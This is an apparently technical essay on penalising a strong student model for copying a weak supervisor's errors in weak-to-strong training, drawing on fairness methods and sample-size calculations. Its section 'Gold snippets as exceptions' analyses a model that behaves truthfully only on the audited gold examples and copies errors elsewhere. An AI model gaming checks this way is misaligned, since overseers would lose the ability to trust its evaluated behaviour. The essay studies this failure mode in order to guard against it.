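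Counting hard answers gives no gradient, so we use fractional counts. If the student gives a snippet a 70% chance of being correct, the snippet counts 0.7 toward the "correct" row of the table and 0.3 toward the "faulty" row. We can then recompute the table for each gold batch and differentiate through it, without an inner training loop. However, this table can't make full use of the student's confidence. For the student in the last section that was always right, but less confident where the supervisor was wrong, the fractional table detects only 0.065 of the 0.722 bits. Sorting f into several bands, or using a small network on f for each class, would detect more but also need more gold labels.

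### The census result

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on the Adult dataset, a set of US census records often used in fairness research. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is sex. They trained a logistic regression once without the adversary and once with it. With the adversary, test accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates for men and women became nearly equal.

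| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 0.0248 | 0.0917 | 0.0647 | 0.0701 |
| False-negative rate | 0.4492 | 0.3667 | 0.4458 | 0.4349 |

Neither remaining difference is statistically significant, but the test set had only 590 women with high incomes, and the data are also compatible with a 5-point difference in the false-negative rates.

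Much of the equality came from new errors in the group that had fewer of them. False positives among women rose from 120 to 313, and false negatives among men from 1,194 to 1,416. The predictor was trained on true outcomes, so any constraint could be expected to reduce its accuracy. A student trained on weak labels has learned errors that the same constraint could correct, which could raise its accuracy. The census result shows that an adversary can close a gap when it has the true label of every training example, but the 1.5-point loss is little evidence of how a student's accuracy would change.

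The first attempts at this experiment failed because the models often ended up closer to demographic parity, which doesn't condition on the true label Y, than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to local minima. The missing term in Y may have contributed, since an adversary that doesn't use Y imposes the unconditional penalty, but they didn't test that.

Such drift would be more harmful in weak-to-strong training. Calculated from the published test counts, income carries only 0.036 bits of information about sex, while in the running example the true label carries 0.278 bits about the weak label, so a truthful student's answers would reveal much more to the adversary. A sensible precaution is to fit the adversary's terms in Y to the gold frequencies before training the student.

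Zhang and colleagues solved the problem with a schedule. At step t, they set α to √t and made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The adversary's weight relative to the main loss therefore grows without limit, reaching 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000. The product of α and the step size still shrinks toward zero, so the updates can settle. A language model fine-tuned for one pass over the 10,000 snippets, in batches of 32, would take only about 313 steps, and α would end near 18.

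### Instability

Zhang and colleagues call adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy", and say that the wrong settings quickly lead to divergence. They prove that if both networks converge, the adversary gains nothing from the predictor's output. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's, which they acknowledge is rarely true of neural networks.

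Training with a standard adversary, which doesn't receive the true label, can give very different results from run to run. When Han and colleagues did this five times on a task of classifying tweets as happy or sad, accuracy averaged 68.1%, with a standard deviation of 10.1 points. When they gave the adversary the class label through a purpose-built layer, the average rose to 70.3% and the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

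A student can also defeat the adversary it trained against without becoming independent of W. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) lists several ways to strengthen an adversary, such as making it larger, resetting its weights at intervals, or using several at once. Using several worked best, but new adversaries trained afterwards could generally still recover the protected attribute. So the final value of L_A is poor evidence that a student has stopped copying. A better check is to train a new adversary on the finished student and score that adversary on gold snippets that neither network has used.

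### Output or hidden layer

The adversary in the loop above receives only the student's final output. Madras and colleagues instead attach it to a hidden layer, so their bound covers every classifier that could be built on that layer, rather than one particular set of answers.

They tested this on insurance records of more than 60,000 patients. They trained a network to represent the records under equalized odds for a measure of health risk, with age above 70 as the protected attribute. They then froze the representation and used it to train new classifiers, with no fairness constraint, to predict insurance claims for ten groups of medical conditions. The hidden-layer adversary reduced the gap between age groups by about 20% on average compared with an unconstrained classifier trained directly on the records, and it had the smallest gap on seven of the ten tasks. An adversary on the output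 did about as well as an ordinary fairness penalty. A separate network could still predict the age group from the hidden layer with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

This is good evidence for using hidden layers when other people will reuse the representation. A student in weak-to-strong training mostly does the task it was trained for, so the stronger guarantee is less useful and may do more harm. The hidden layers of a pretrained language model contain many facts about the input. If the supervisor rejects every long snippet, any layer that encodes length reveals W even after we fix Y. The penalty would then push the student to erase length, which it may need to judge the code. A hidden layer also has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, enough for the adversary to memorize 400 snippets. For a student with one task, I would start with the output.

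### One adversary per class

The simplest way to give the adversary the true label is to append Y to its other inputs. But an adversary that is linear in f and Y fits the same relationship between f and W in both classes, so it can miss a student that follows the supervisor on correct code and contradicts it on faulty code. Separate adversaries for each class avoid this problem, but each learns from only part of the gold set. As a compromise, Han and colleagues propose a layer that adds the output of a component shared by all classes to the output of a component specific to the example's class.

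They constructed their training set of tweets so that the protected attribute, a dialect, agrees with the true label in 80% of cases, with shares of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40% in the four combinations of dialect and label. This association happens to be as strong as the one between our supervisor's labels and the truth in the running example. Without an adversary, accuracy was 72.3% and their measure of the gap was 39 points. With the class-specific layer, the gap fell to 5 points and accuracy to 70.3%. All 100,000 training tweets had a true label.

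Comparisons between the designs are less clear. The table gives results for the models with the smallest gap among those that lost at most 5% in accuracy. The biographies dataset has 28 classes, each a profession.

| Adversary | Gap, tweets (points) | Gap, biographies (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No true label | 7.1 | 38.0 |
| True label appended | 6.3 | 40.1 |
| Separate adversaries | 4.7 | 34.5 |
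| Shared and class-specific components | 4.8 | 36.3 |

Appending the label made little difference, and on the biographies the gap was slightly larger with it. Han and colleagues prefer the combined layer to separate adversaries because it was about one point better on a measure that combines accuracy and fairness. I wouldn't put much weight on that difference, since the gap had standard deviations of 1 to 5 points over five runs. The adversary's structure seems to matter more than its size, because an adversary with more parameters but no true label didn't match the combined layer's gap on either dataset.

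They also tried giving rare combinations of class and attribute more weight in the adversary's training, but this didn't help in any of their tests. In the running example, it would make the 40 snippets in each error cell count as much as the 160 in each of the others. Madras and colleagues found that an adversary loss that weights all cells equally gave a better balance than cross-entropy in a comparison that used demographic parity, so it is still unclear whether weighting helps.

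A penalty that conditions on the class can still miss differences within a class. In *On the Fairness ROAD*, Grari, Laugel and colleagues (2023) trained predictors against an adversary for demographic parity, then measured the remaining gap in separate age groups. The gap varied widely and was sometimes large, especially in the smaller groups. Similarly, a student could copy the supervisor on one kind of code and tend to contradict it on another, and the two effects could cancel out in the average. The paper's method gives more weight to the regions where the adversary predicts best and limits how concentrated the weights can become. The gold set has about 80 supervisor errors, so any one region would contain few of them.

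### Comparison with resampled weak labels

Romano, Bates and Candès (2020), in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes*, build P(W|Y) into the data, so they don't need an adversary that represents it. For each gold snippet, we draw a substitute weak label from P(W|Y), ignoring the student's output. A correct snippet gets "correct" with 80% probability and "faulty" with 20%. The substitute labels satisfy equalized odds by construction. Romano and colleagues prove that the student satisfies it if and only if the joint distribution of output, weak label and true label is the same with the real weak labels as with the substitutes. They turn the difference between the two distributions into a differentiable penalty and a formal test for finished models.

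One way to use this in the training loop is to train the adversary to distinguish real triples from resampled ones. The relationship between W and Y is the same in both sets, so it doesn't help the adversary. If the student is truthful, its output is Y itself, so even an adversary that ignores Y can't tell the two sets apart. A weak adversary may therefore miss some copying, but it doesn't penalize truthful answers, so training doesn't drift toward the unconditional solution.

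The same weight penalizes the copier less in this version. With equal numbers of real and resampled triples, the best possible adversary gains only 0.208 bits against the copier, compared with 0.722 bits in the original version, so the weight has to exceed about 3.5 instead of 1 to make the copier do worse than the truthful student. The method also needs an estimate of P(W|Y), which is only two numbers for binary labels. Shuffling the weak labels among gold snippets with the same true label reproduces the gold frequencies exactly.

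### Penalties without an adversary

If the student gives hard answers, the adversary is unnecessary. Madras and colleagues point out that with their loss, training against an optimal adversary that receives only the answers and the labels is equivalent to adding the gap itself to the objective. We can compute that gap from the four cells.

A closely related penalty uses residuals. For each gold snippet, let r be the weak label, coded as 1 or 0, minus the average weak label for snippets with the same true label. That average is 0.8 for correct snippets, so r is 0.2 if the supervisor passed the snippet and −0.8 if it didn't. Among correct snippets, the average of the student's output f times r is 0.16 times the difference in average f between snippets the supervisor passed and those it rejected. Squaring this average in each class and adding the results gives a smooth penalty that needs no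 second network. Woodworth and colleagues proposed a simpler condition, equalized correlations, which pools the classes into one correlation. That correlation can be zero when a gap in one class cancels an opposite gap in the other.

Both versions compare only averages. Suppose the student gives correct snippets a probability of 75% when the supervisor passed them, and 60% or 90%, equally often, when the supervisor rejected them. The average is 75% in both cases, so the penalty is zero, but the student's output reveals W completely.

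Kernel methods detect such differences by comparing outputs in pairs. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, developed one called CIRCE. With binary labels and a batch of B gold snippets, a version of it is

(1 / (B(B − 1))) Σ k(fᵢ, fⱼ) rᵢrⱼ,

summed over pairs with the same true label, where k is large when two outputs are similar. The product rᵢrⱼ is positive if the supervisor was right on both snippets or wrong on both, and negative otherwise. If the student's output is unrelated to W within each class, the terms tend to cancel. If similar outputs go with similar residuals, they add up. With a suitable k, the underlying quantity is zero only under equalized odds.

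An earlier kernel measure and a residual-based measure require a new regression of the student's output on Y in every batch, because the student keeps changing. CIRCE needs only a regression of W on Y, which we can do once before training. In binary classification that regression consists of two frequencies, so doing it only once saves little computation. Small batches are still a problem for all of these penalties, because a batch of 32 gold snippets contains on average only about three from each error cell.

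Pogodin and colleagues tested CIRCE on images. In one task the network had to predict a shape's vertical position without relying on its horizontal position. The two were related in the training data but not in the test data. The residual measure did about as well as CIRCE when the relationship was linear, but it did poorly when the relationship was nonlinear, and CIRCE did best there. They didn't compare any of these methods with an adversary.

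### Graded scores and free text

Many weak supervisors give scores instead of verdicts, as a reward model does when it rates a chatbot's reply. An adversary trained with squared error to predict such a score learns only the average score for each output and true label, so it can miss a student whose output reveals how widely the supervisor's scores vary. In work on insurance pricing, Grari and colleagues use two networks that transform the prediction and the attribute to make them as strongly correlated as possible. This maximal correlation is zero only if the prediction and the attribute are independent. They train one such pair of networks for each value of the true outcome and merge rare values, such as two or more insurance claims. With few gold labels, merging would soon become necessary. If the true label and the supervisor's score both run from 1 to 5, there are 25 combinations, and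 400 gold examples give an average of only 16 for each. CIRCE was designed for continuous labels and pools information across nearby grades, so it seems better suited to this case.

Free text raises a technical problem and a more basic one. The technical problem is that gradients don't pass through sampled words. Reinforcement learning gets around this by treating the penalty as a negative reward. For a gold example on which the student writes the text T, the student would lose

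λ log₂ [q(W|T,Y) / p(W|Y)],

where q is the adversary's prediction. Averaged over gold examples, this is λ times the conditional penalty if the adversary is optimal.

The more basic problem is that a truthful text can reveal W. If the supervisor rejects all long code, for example, an adversary can infer the weak label from a review that quotes a long function. The student would then lose reward for describing the code accurately. It is safer to penalize only the verdict, such as the probability that the student gives to "correct" after writing its review. However, this penalty would miss faulty reasoning that the student copied from the supervisor into its review, as long as the verdict didn't depend on W.

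The experiments on adversaries offer little guidance on either problem. Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, and Han and colleagues trained classifiers with about a million parameters on top of frozen text encoders. Neither group fine-tuned a language model or reward model, and neither derived W from a weaker model's labels.

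## How many true labels the penalty needs

Every version of the conditional penalty compares the student's answers on snippets the supervisor got right with its answers on snippets the supervisor got wrong. In the running example's gold set of 400, the supervisor got only about 40 snippets per class wrong. Most of the noise in the comparison comes from these small groups, and a larger gold set helps mainly by adding a few more snippets to them.

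### The smallest cell

Suppose the gold set has 500 snippets, the classes are balanced and the supervisor is right 80% of the time. Each class then has about 50 snippets that the supervisor got wrong and 200 that it got right. If the student passes a share r of the m snippets in a cell, the standard error of that share (roughly, its typical distance from the true rate) is √(r(1 − r)/m), which is largest when r is one half. The variances of the two cells add up, so the standard error of the gap is

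√(0.25/50 + 0.25/200) = √(0.005 + 0.00125) = 0.079.

The 50 errors account for four-fifths of the variance. Verifying another 200 snippets that the supervisor got right would lower the standard error only to 0.075, while verifying another 50 that it got wrong would lower it to 0.061.

By convention, a gap is detected if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 16 points here. A true gap of exactly that size is detected only half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap has to be 2.8 standard errors, or 22 points.

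The table repeats the calculation for better supervisors. The cost column assumes that a student that didn't copy would do as well on the examples the supervisor mislabels as on the rest.

| Supervisor's accuracy | Errors per class in 500 labels | Standard error of the gap | Gap detected half the time | Accuracy lost to a gap of that size | Labels for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
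| 80% | 50 | 0.079 | 16 points | 3.1 points | 2,450 |
| 90% | 25 | 0.105 | 21 points | 2.1 points | 4,360 |
| 95% | 12 or 13 | 0.145 | 28 points | 1.4 points | 8,260 |

A more accurate supervisor's errors are therefore harder to learn from, because there are fewer of them, but they also reduce accuracy less. From the first row to the last, the gap that can go undetected with 500 labels nearly doubles, while the accuracy lost to it falls by more than half.

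The 400 labels in the running example are enough to detect the leaning student from the first table, whose gap is 35 points with a standard error of 7.9, but not to tell a student with a 10-point gap from one with no gap.

Fewer than 400 labels are available for this test, because snippets used to train the adversary can't also be used to evaluate the result. Splitting the gold set in half leaves 20 errors per class for the final check. The standard error can then be as high as 0.125, and the size a gap must be to be detected half the time rises to about 25 points.

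Measuring the penalty in bits doesn't avoid the problem, because an adversary fitted to a finite set of true labels finds some pattern by chance, even when the student is independent of the supervisor. In standard theory, with yes-or-no answers and 400 labels, this spurious gain averages 0.0036 bits and exceeds 0.011 bits one time in twenty. For a student that is about 90% accurate, a real gap of about 9 points would produce 0.011 bits. The spurious gain is larger for a more flexible adversary, and averages four times as much if the adversary sorts the student's confidence into five bands.

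### A bound of 103,000 labels

Woodworth and colleagues give a guarantee that doesn't depend on the normal approximation. They start from the observation that a finite sample can almost never show a gap of exactly zero. If a class has 41 supervisor errors and 157 correct labels, for example, the student's two rates can be equal only if both are 0% or both are 100%. So they fix a tolerance α and test whether the larger of the two measured gaps exceeds α/2. They prove that this test distinguishes a true gap of zero from one of at least α, with probability above 1 − δ, whenever

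n > 16 log(32/δ) / (α² P_min),

where log is the natural logarithm and P_min is the probability of the smallest cell. In the running example P_min is 0.1. For a gap of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 16 × 6.46 / (0.01 × 0.1), or about 103,000 gold labels. That is ten times the number of snippets in the whole dataset. With a 95% accurate supervisor it would be about 414,000.

The normal approximation suggests 1,200 labels if a 10-point gap only has to equal 1.96 standard errors. The table adds one requirement at a time to show where the difference comes from.

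| Requirement | Gold labels |
|---|---|
| A 10-point gap in one class equals 1.96 standard errors | 1,200 |
| The estimate is within 5 points of the truth, so a cutoff at 5 can separate 0 from 10 | 4,800 |
| This holds in both classes at once, 95% of the time | 6,250 |
| Each cell's rate is within 2.5 points, with a sixteenth of the allowed failure probability | 34,900 |
| Hoeffding's inequality replaces the normal approximation | 51,700 |
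| A cell may hold only half of its expected examples | 103,400 |

The second and third rows describe a harder task than the first, and anyone who wants a reliable verdict on a 10-point gap needs the additional labels. The last three rows come from the method of proof. The proof bounds the error in each cell separately and adds the two bounds, although independent errors partly cancel and the larger cell has a smaller error. Hoeffding's inequality is looser than the normal approximation because it holds for any rate and any sample size. The last step guards against a gold set that happens to contain very few supervisor errors, but in a sample this large, a cell would almost never fall to half its expected size.

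So 103,000 labels are sufficient, but about 6,000 should be enough. The bound still shows how the number of labels scales, because the normal approximation has the same dependence on α² and nearly the same dependence on the rarest cell. In both, halving the gap to be detected quadruples the labels needed. Woodworth and colleagues say that the dependence on the rarest cell is unavoidable, and that learning under the constraint takes about as many samples as detection, up to a constant factor and a term for the model's complexity.

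*Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?* (Ji, Smyth and Steyvers, 2020) reports a similar number for a different reason. It simulates a classifier that recognizes 95% of positive cases in one group and 90% in the other. The smaller group makes up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group is positive. Estimating the 5-point gap to within 1 point, with 95% probability, takes at least 96,000 labels. This figure has no slack from a proof, and the normal approximation gives almost the same answer. It is large because the estimate must be so precise. In the paper's tests on real fairness datasets with 50 to 200 labels, many estimates were two or three times the true gap, and a fairly large share had the wrong sign.

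Experiments in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) give numbers between these extremes. A sequential audit draws examples one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. Auditing one model that met the equal-opportunity standard took an average of 2,711 examples when the auditor saw only decisions, and 1,060 when it saw scores. Audits of models close to the allowed limit often reached no verdict after roughly 2,500 to 3,000 examples, and scores didn't consistently help. The audits used only examples whose true label was positive, so a random gold set with balanced classes would need twice as many. According to the paper, the score-based audits also measure a proxy for the gap.

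### What 500 labels achieved in a fairness experiment

Training might need fewer labels than measurement, because a penalty can push a student in a useful direction without anyone knowing the size of the gap. In *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) tested how small the adversary's dataset can be, using the same census records as Zhang and colleagues. They trained the adversary to predict sex from their network's single hidden layer of 128 units, with sex labels for only 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 people. To make the penalty conditional, they restricted the adversary's data to one income class instead of giving it the true label.

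Without an adversary, the difference between men and women in the rate of correct predictions was 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 points among high earners. An adversary trained on only 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a marked effect on these gaps in most cases. Beutel and colleagues didn't test smaller sets, so the experiment doesn't show at what size the effect disappears.

The results depended heavily on whether the adversary's data was balanced between men and women. Only 15% of the high earners were women, so a random sample of 2,000 high earners contains about 300 women, and a balanced sample contains 1,000. With balanced data, the gaps shrank more and the results varied less over ten runs with the same settings, but accuracy also fell further.

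The result from Beutel and colleagues is encouraging, but their 500 labels aren't comparable to 500 gold labels here. The census data included the true outcome for every person, and they treated only the attribute as scarce, so they could pick 250 men and 250 women from one income class. The equivalent here would be 250 correct snippets that the supervisor passed and 250 that it rejected, but an expert has to judge the code before anyone can pick these out. With an 80% accurate supervisor, one snippet in ten is correct code that the supervisor rejected, so finding 250 of them takes about 2,500 random gold labels. With a 95% accurate supervisor, it takes 10,000. Giving more weight to the few supervisor errors in a small gold set is no substitute because it adds no new examples, and it didn't help Han and colleagues.

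The experiment also differs in its network, which had 128 units and was trained on tabular data. Training used each of the 500 examples about 6,400 times (100,000 steps with batches of 32), and the gaps still shrank on a separate test set. But a network that small has limited capacity to memorize individual records. A pretrained language model could probably memorize 500 snippets after far fewer repetitions, and neither this experiment nor the calculations above show how many labels would prevent that.

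### Choosing which snippets to verify

If supervisor errors are the scarce resource, we could look for them deliberately instead of verifying snippets at random. Whether this is safe depends on how the search selects snippets.

The weak label, which is known for every snippet, can safely be used to choose which snippets to verify. The student's rates are compared within groups that share a weak label and a true label, so verifying more snippets with one weak label changes the size of these groups but not the student's expected rate in any of them. This helps when the errors are concentrated in one weak label. It doesn't help in the running example, because both weak labels are equally common and equally reliable.

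Suppose instead that only 10% of the code is faulty, and the supervisor rejects 80% of the faulty code and 5% of the correct code. It rejects 12.5% of all snippets, and over a third of those rejections are wrong. The table compares a random gold set of 400 snippets with one that takes 200 from each weak label.

| | Correct, passed | Correct, rejected | Faulty, rejected | Faulty, passed | Standard error, correct code | Standard error, faulty code |
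|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 342 | 18 | 32 | 8 | 0.121 | 0.198 |
| 200 from each weak label | 195 | 72 | 128 | 5 | 0.069 | 0.238 |

The second method finds four times as many wrongly rejected snippets, which cuts the standard error for correct code by more than 40%. But it finds fewer faulty snippets that the supervisor passed, so the estimate for faulty code gets worse.

The sample also makes the supervisor appear to reject 27% of correct code, when the real figure is 5%. An adversary trained on these snippets would start from the wrong P(W|Y), and the penalty in bits would be wrong too. Weighting each snippet by the inverse of its probability of selection corrects this. Relative to a random sample, a rejected snippet gets a weight of 0.125/0.5 = 0.25 and a passed one gets 0.875/0.5 = 1.75. The 72 wrongly rejected snippets then count as 18 and the 195 correct snippets that passed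 count as 342, which restores the 5%. In the training loop, the same weights multiply each snippet's contribution to the adversary's loss.

Choosing snippets where the student and the supervisor disagree makes the sample depend on the student's answers, which are the thing being measured. This method seems better only because one of the two must be wrong on each chosen snippet. The next table shows results for the leaning student on correct code in the original example. This student disagrees with the supervisor on 16% of all snippets. Sample counts are averages over many draws, and a positive gap means the student does better where the supervisor was right.

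| Snippets verified | Supervisor right: student right / wrong | Supervisor wrong: student right / wrong | Student's accuracy where supervisor right | Student's accuracy where supervisor wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | 3,800 / 200 | 600 / 400 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 200 at random | 152 / 8 | 24 / 16 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |
| 200 disagreements | 0 / 50 | 150 / 0 | 0% | 100% | −100 points |
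| 100 disagreements, 100 agreements | 90.5 / 25 | 75 / 9.5 | 78% | 89% | −10 points |
| The same, weighted | 3,800 / 200 | 600 / 400 | 95% | 60% | 35 points |

When the gold set contains only examples where the student and supervisor disagree, every student appears never to copy, however much it actually does. The mixed sample still gives a gap with the wrong sign, −10 points. A penalty trained on that sample without weighting the examples would push the student to close the gap, which it could do by copying more.

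Medical researchers have met this problem in discrepancy analysis, where they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect reference and apply a further test only to patients on whom the two disagree. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that this gives biased estimates and is typically not recommended. *Methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a related problem in two studies of police drug evaluations, which gave toxicology tests only to people who had failed the officers' evaluation. The studies therefore didn't count drug users whom the officers had missed, which made the evaluation look more sensitive than it was.

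Weighting each snippet by the inverse of its selection probability corrects the bias in the mixed sample. Across both classes, that sample contains 200 of the 1,600 disagreements and 200 of the 8,400 agreements, so each disagreement gets a weight of 8 and each agreement a weight of 42. Weighting can't correct a sample of disagreements alone, because agreements had no chance of being selected. If the selection probabilities are recorded when the snippets are chosen, the weights remain valid for later versions of the student, even though those versions will disagree with the supervisor on different snippets.

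After weighting, however, searching for disagreements barely reduces the standard error of the gap, which is 7.8 points for the mixed sample and 7.9 for a random sample. The mixed sample contains about 85 supervisor errors per class instead of 40, but the student avoided most of the additional errors. The errors it copied are among the agreements, where 9.5 snippets now represent 400. The best split for this student assigns about 22% of the labels to disagreements, close to their 16% share of the data.

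Even a screen independent of the student gives only a modest improvement. Suppose a second small model marks 20% of the snippets as suspicious, and these include 60% of the supervisor's errors. Using half the labels on them raises the number of errors per class from 40 to 70. But these errors have unequal weights, so the 70 are only about as informative as 45 from a random sample. The best split of labels between marked and unmarked snippets raises this to 48. A screen has to be very good to beat random sampling by much, and random sampling needs no weights that someone could later lose or forget to apply.

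### Using the unlabeled snippets

The 9,600 unlabeled snippets can also sharpen the estimate, because each has a weak label and an answer from the student. An identity from Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, shows how this helps. Let f be 1 if the student passes a snippet and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that the snippet is correct, given everything known about it. Then, for snippets with weak label w,

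P(f = 1 | Y = correct, W = w) = E[p f | W = w] / E[p | W = w].

A snippet that is 70% likely to be correct counts as 0.7 of a correct snippet. The right-hand side doesn't contain the true label, so once we have p from the gold set, we can estimate the right-hand side by averaging over all 10,000 snippets.

The simplest way to get p is to use the gold frequencies for each combination of student answer and weak label. The leaning student passes 16% of the snippets that the supervisor rejected, and 75% of those are correct. It rejects the other 84%, of which 9.5% are correct. Its pass rate on correct code that the supervisor rejected is therefore

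(0.16 × 0.75) / (0.16 × 0.75 + 0.84 × 0.095) = 60%.

The gold set is needed only to estimate the 75% and the 9.5%, because the full dataset gives the split between 16% and 84% almost exactly. This lowers the standard error of the gap from 7.9 to about 6.5 points, as would a random gold set of about 600.

A better estimate of p brings a larger gain. Ji and colleagues use the model's confidence. For each group, they fit a three-parameter curve that converts the model's score into a probability that the true label is positive, then apply it to the unlabeled examples. They know everyone's group but only a few true outcomes, so their problem is closer to weak-to-strong training than most fairness research is. In one test on census data, they estimated how much the share of high earners a model recognizes differs between men and women. For a small neural network, the estimate from 200 true labels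 alone was off by 16.3 points on average. A large error is expected, because 200 such records contain only seven or eight high-earning women. Adding the unlabeled records reduced the average error to 4.3 points. The gain was smaller for some models, and in one comparison on credit data the unlabeled examples made the estimate slightly worse.

This method's weakness is that the curve may have the wrong shape. Ji and colleagues report that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, reproduced the problem in a simulation with 400 labeled and 20,000 unlabeled examples. When the curve didn't fit, the 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 labels, coverage fell below 40%, because the intervals narrowed while the bias stayed. The method also underestimated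 the gap, which is the more dangerous error when checking whether a student copies.

Gao and Gronsbell's own method also predicts the missing true labels, but it fits the prediction separately in each group and always includes the model's score and its yes-or-no answer among the inputs. This makes the prediction errors average out in the quantities that determine the gap, even if the prediction model is wrong. The method can also use other information, such as a patient's age or, for code, a snippet's length and automatic test results. On hospital records from 872 patients whose depression status was known and 28,766 for whom it wasn't, the method reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between racial groups by at least 43.5%. With the same reduction in the running example, 400 gold labels would give an estimate as precise as about 700 would without the method.

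Prediction-powered inference, a related method that Gao and Gronsbell compare with theirs, corrects the predictions more directly. It averages a model's predictions over the unlabeled examples, then adds the average difference between truth and prediction on the labeled ones. If the predictions are always 5 points too high, this correction removes those 5 points. If they are accurate, the correction varies little from sample to sample, so a small gold set is enough to estimate it. For code, the predictions could come from any strong model that judges correctness, even one that nobody would trust to supply the labels itself.

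None of these methods creates new supervisor errors to learn from, and all of them assume that the gold snippets are representative of the unlabeled ones. Gao and Gronsbell allow random sampling within each group, which here means within each weak label, but say that other kinds of selection need a correction such as inverse weighting. They also require the model to have been trained on separate data, so the gold snippets used for measurement should be held out from training. The unlabeled snippets should be new too, but they are easy to get because they need only a weak label.

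## Whether the effect reaches inputs whose truth is unknown

The adversary receives the student's output only on the 400 gold snippets, but the penalty is supposed to change the student's answers on the other 9,600 and on new code too. That happens if the student makes a general change, such as relying less on a snippet's length. But a large model can instead lower the penalty by treating the gold snippets as exceptions.

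### Gold snippets as exceptions

Suppose the student can recognize the gold snippets. Its training objective then has three parts:

0.04 L_gold + 0.96 L_rest + λ I_gold(f;W|Y),

where L_gold and L_rest are its average losses on the weak labels of the two groups. Copying the supervisor outside the gold set brings L_rest to zero, and no term penalizes it. On the gold set, a student that has memorized the true labels has f = Y, so

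I_gold(Y;W|Y) = H(W|Y) − H(W|Y,Y) = 0.

The only remaining loss is on the gold weak labels, and it is 0.04 × 0.722 = 0.029 bits for every λ. Copying the weak labels on the gold snippets too would remove this loss but add a penalty of 0.722λ, so not copying them gives a lower total whenever λ is above 0.04.

| Student | Accuracy | Loss on W (bits) | Measured penalty (bits) | Total at weight 2 (bits) | Gap outside the gold set |
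|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everywhere | 80% | 0 | 0.722 | 1.444 | 100 points |
| Truthful everywhere | 100% | 0.722 | 0 | 0.722 | 0 |
| Truthful on gold, copies elsewhere | 80.8% | 0.029 | 0 | 0.029 | 100 points |
| Undecided on gold, copies elsewhere | 78.8% | 0.040 | 0 | 0.040 | 100 points |

The student in the last row gives every gold snippet a 50% chance of being correct. A constant output carries no information about W, so this student avoids the penalty just by recognizing the 400 gold snippets, without knowing any true labels.

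In fairness research, the same failure usually comes from the main loss. A classifier trained on true labels can fit them perfectly, so that f = Y on all its training data and the penalty disappears. In weak-to-strong training, a student that fits its labels perfectly has f = W, which makes the penalty largest. The student can remove the penalty only by learning exceptions to the weak labels, about 80 if it answers truthfully on the gold set. The penalty itself therefore has to drive the memorization, which may happen more slowly. But if an engineer also uses the 400 true labels as ordinary training targets, as would be natural, the main loss drives the memorization, as in fairness research.

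### What happened in fairness training

*Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues, 2022) tested how the effect of a penalty depends on network size. The penalty was MinDiff, a method in Google's TensorFlow that penalizes differences between two groups' outputs among examples of the positive class, so it covers only half of equalized odds. One task was to recognize blond hair in 162,770 photographs of celebrities. Only 6% of the blond people were men, and networks trained without the penalty missed blond men far more often than blond women.

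They varied the number of channels in the network's layers. Networks with at least 11 channels in the first block could fit the training data perfectly. The table gives the gap between men and women in the rate of missed blond hair on test images, averaged over ten runs.

| Channels in first block | Gap without penalty (points) | Gap with the largest penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48.8 | 37.1 |
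| 9 | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| 19 | 44.0 | 41.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.6 |

In a large network, the training loss and the gap on the training images both reached zero after about 20,000 steps, so the penalty had nothing left to reduce. Veldanda and colleagues call this an "illusion of fairness". The contrast with smaller networks on this dataset comes mostly from the narrowest one, whose penalized gap has a margin of error of about 6 points. The result was clearer on a second dataset, with birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Larger penalties reduced the gap substantially in small models but had no visible effect in large ones.

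In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) tried an equalized-odds penalty on a network that detects five conditions in chest X-rays. They used 80% of their 223,413 images for training and the other 20% for validation. In one run they applied the penalty to the training images, and in another to the validation images. They measured fairness by the AUC, which is the probability that the network scores a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The table shows the average difference in AUC between men and women.

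| Penalty applied to | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Training images | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Validation images | 0.003 | 0.009 | 0.091 |

In the last column, the penalty appears to have nearly doubled the gap, but the test set had only 234 images. On the validation set, which had about 44,700, applying the penalty to the training images left the gap unchanged. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the penalty had no effect than that it did harm. Overfitting may not be the only reason the penalty failed to narrow the gap. When Cherepanova and colleagues applied it to the validation images, the gap on those images grew slightly, and they conclude that such penalties are poor proxies for a difference in AUC. As printed, their formula also divides each group's errors by the size of the whole group, whereas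 equalized odds would divide them by the number of group members with the same true label.

A face-recognition test in the same paper compares familiar with unfamiliar inputs. The training rule required a wider separation between women's faces. On new photographs of people from the training set, the accuracy gap between men and women fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points. On people the network had never seen, the gap rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points. The result shows how a change can be specific to the training cases, although the rule was neither a penalty nor a form of equalized odds.

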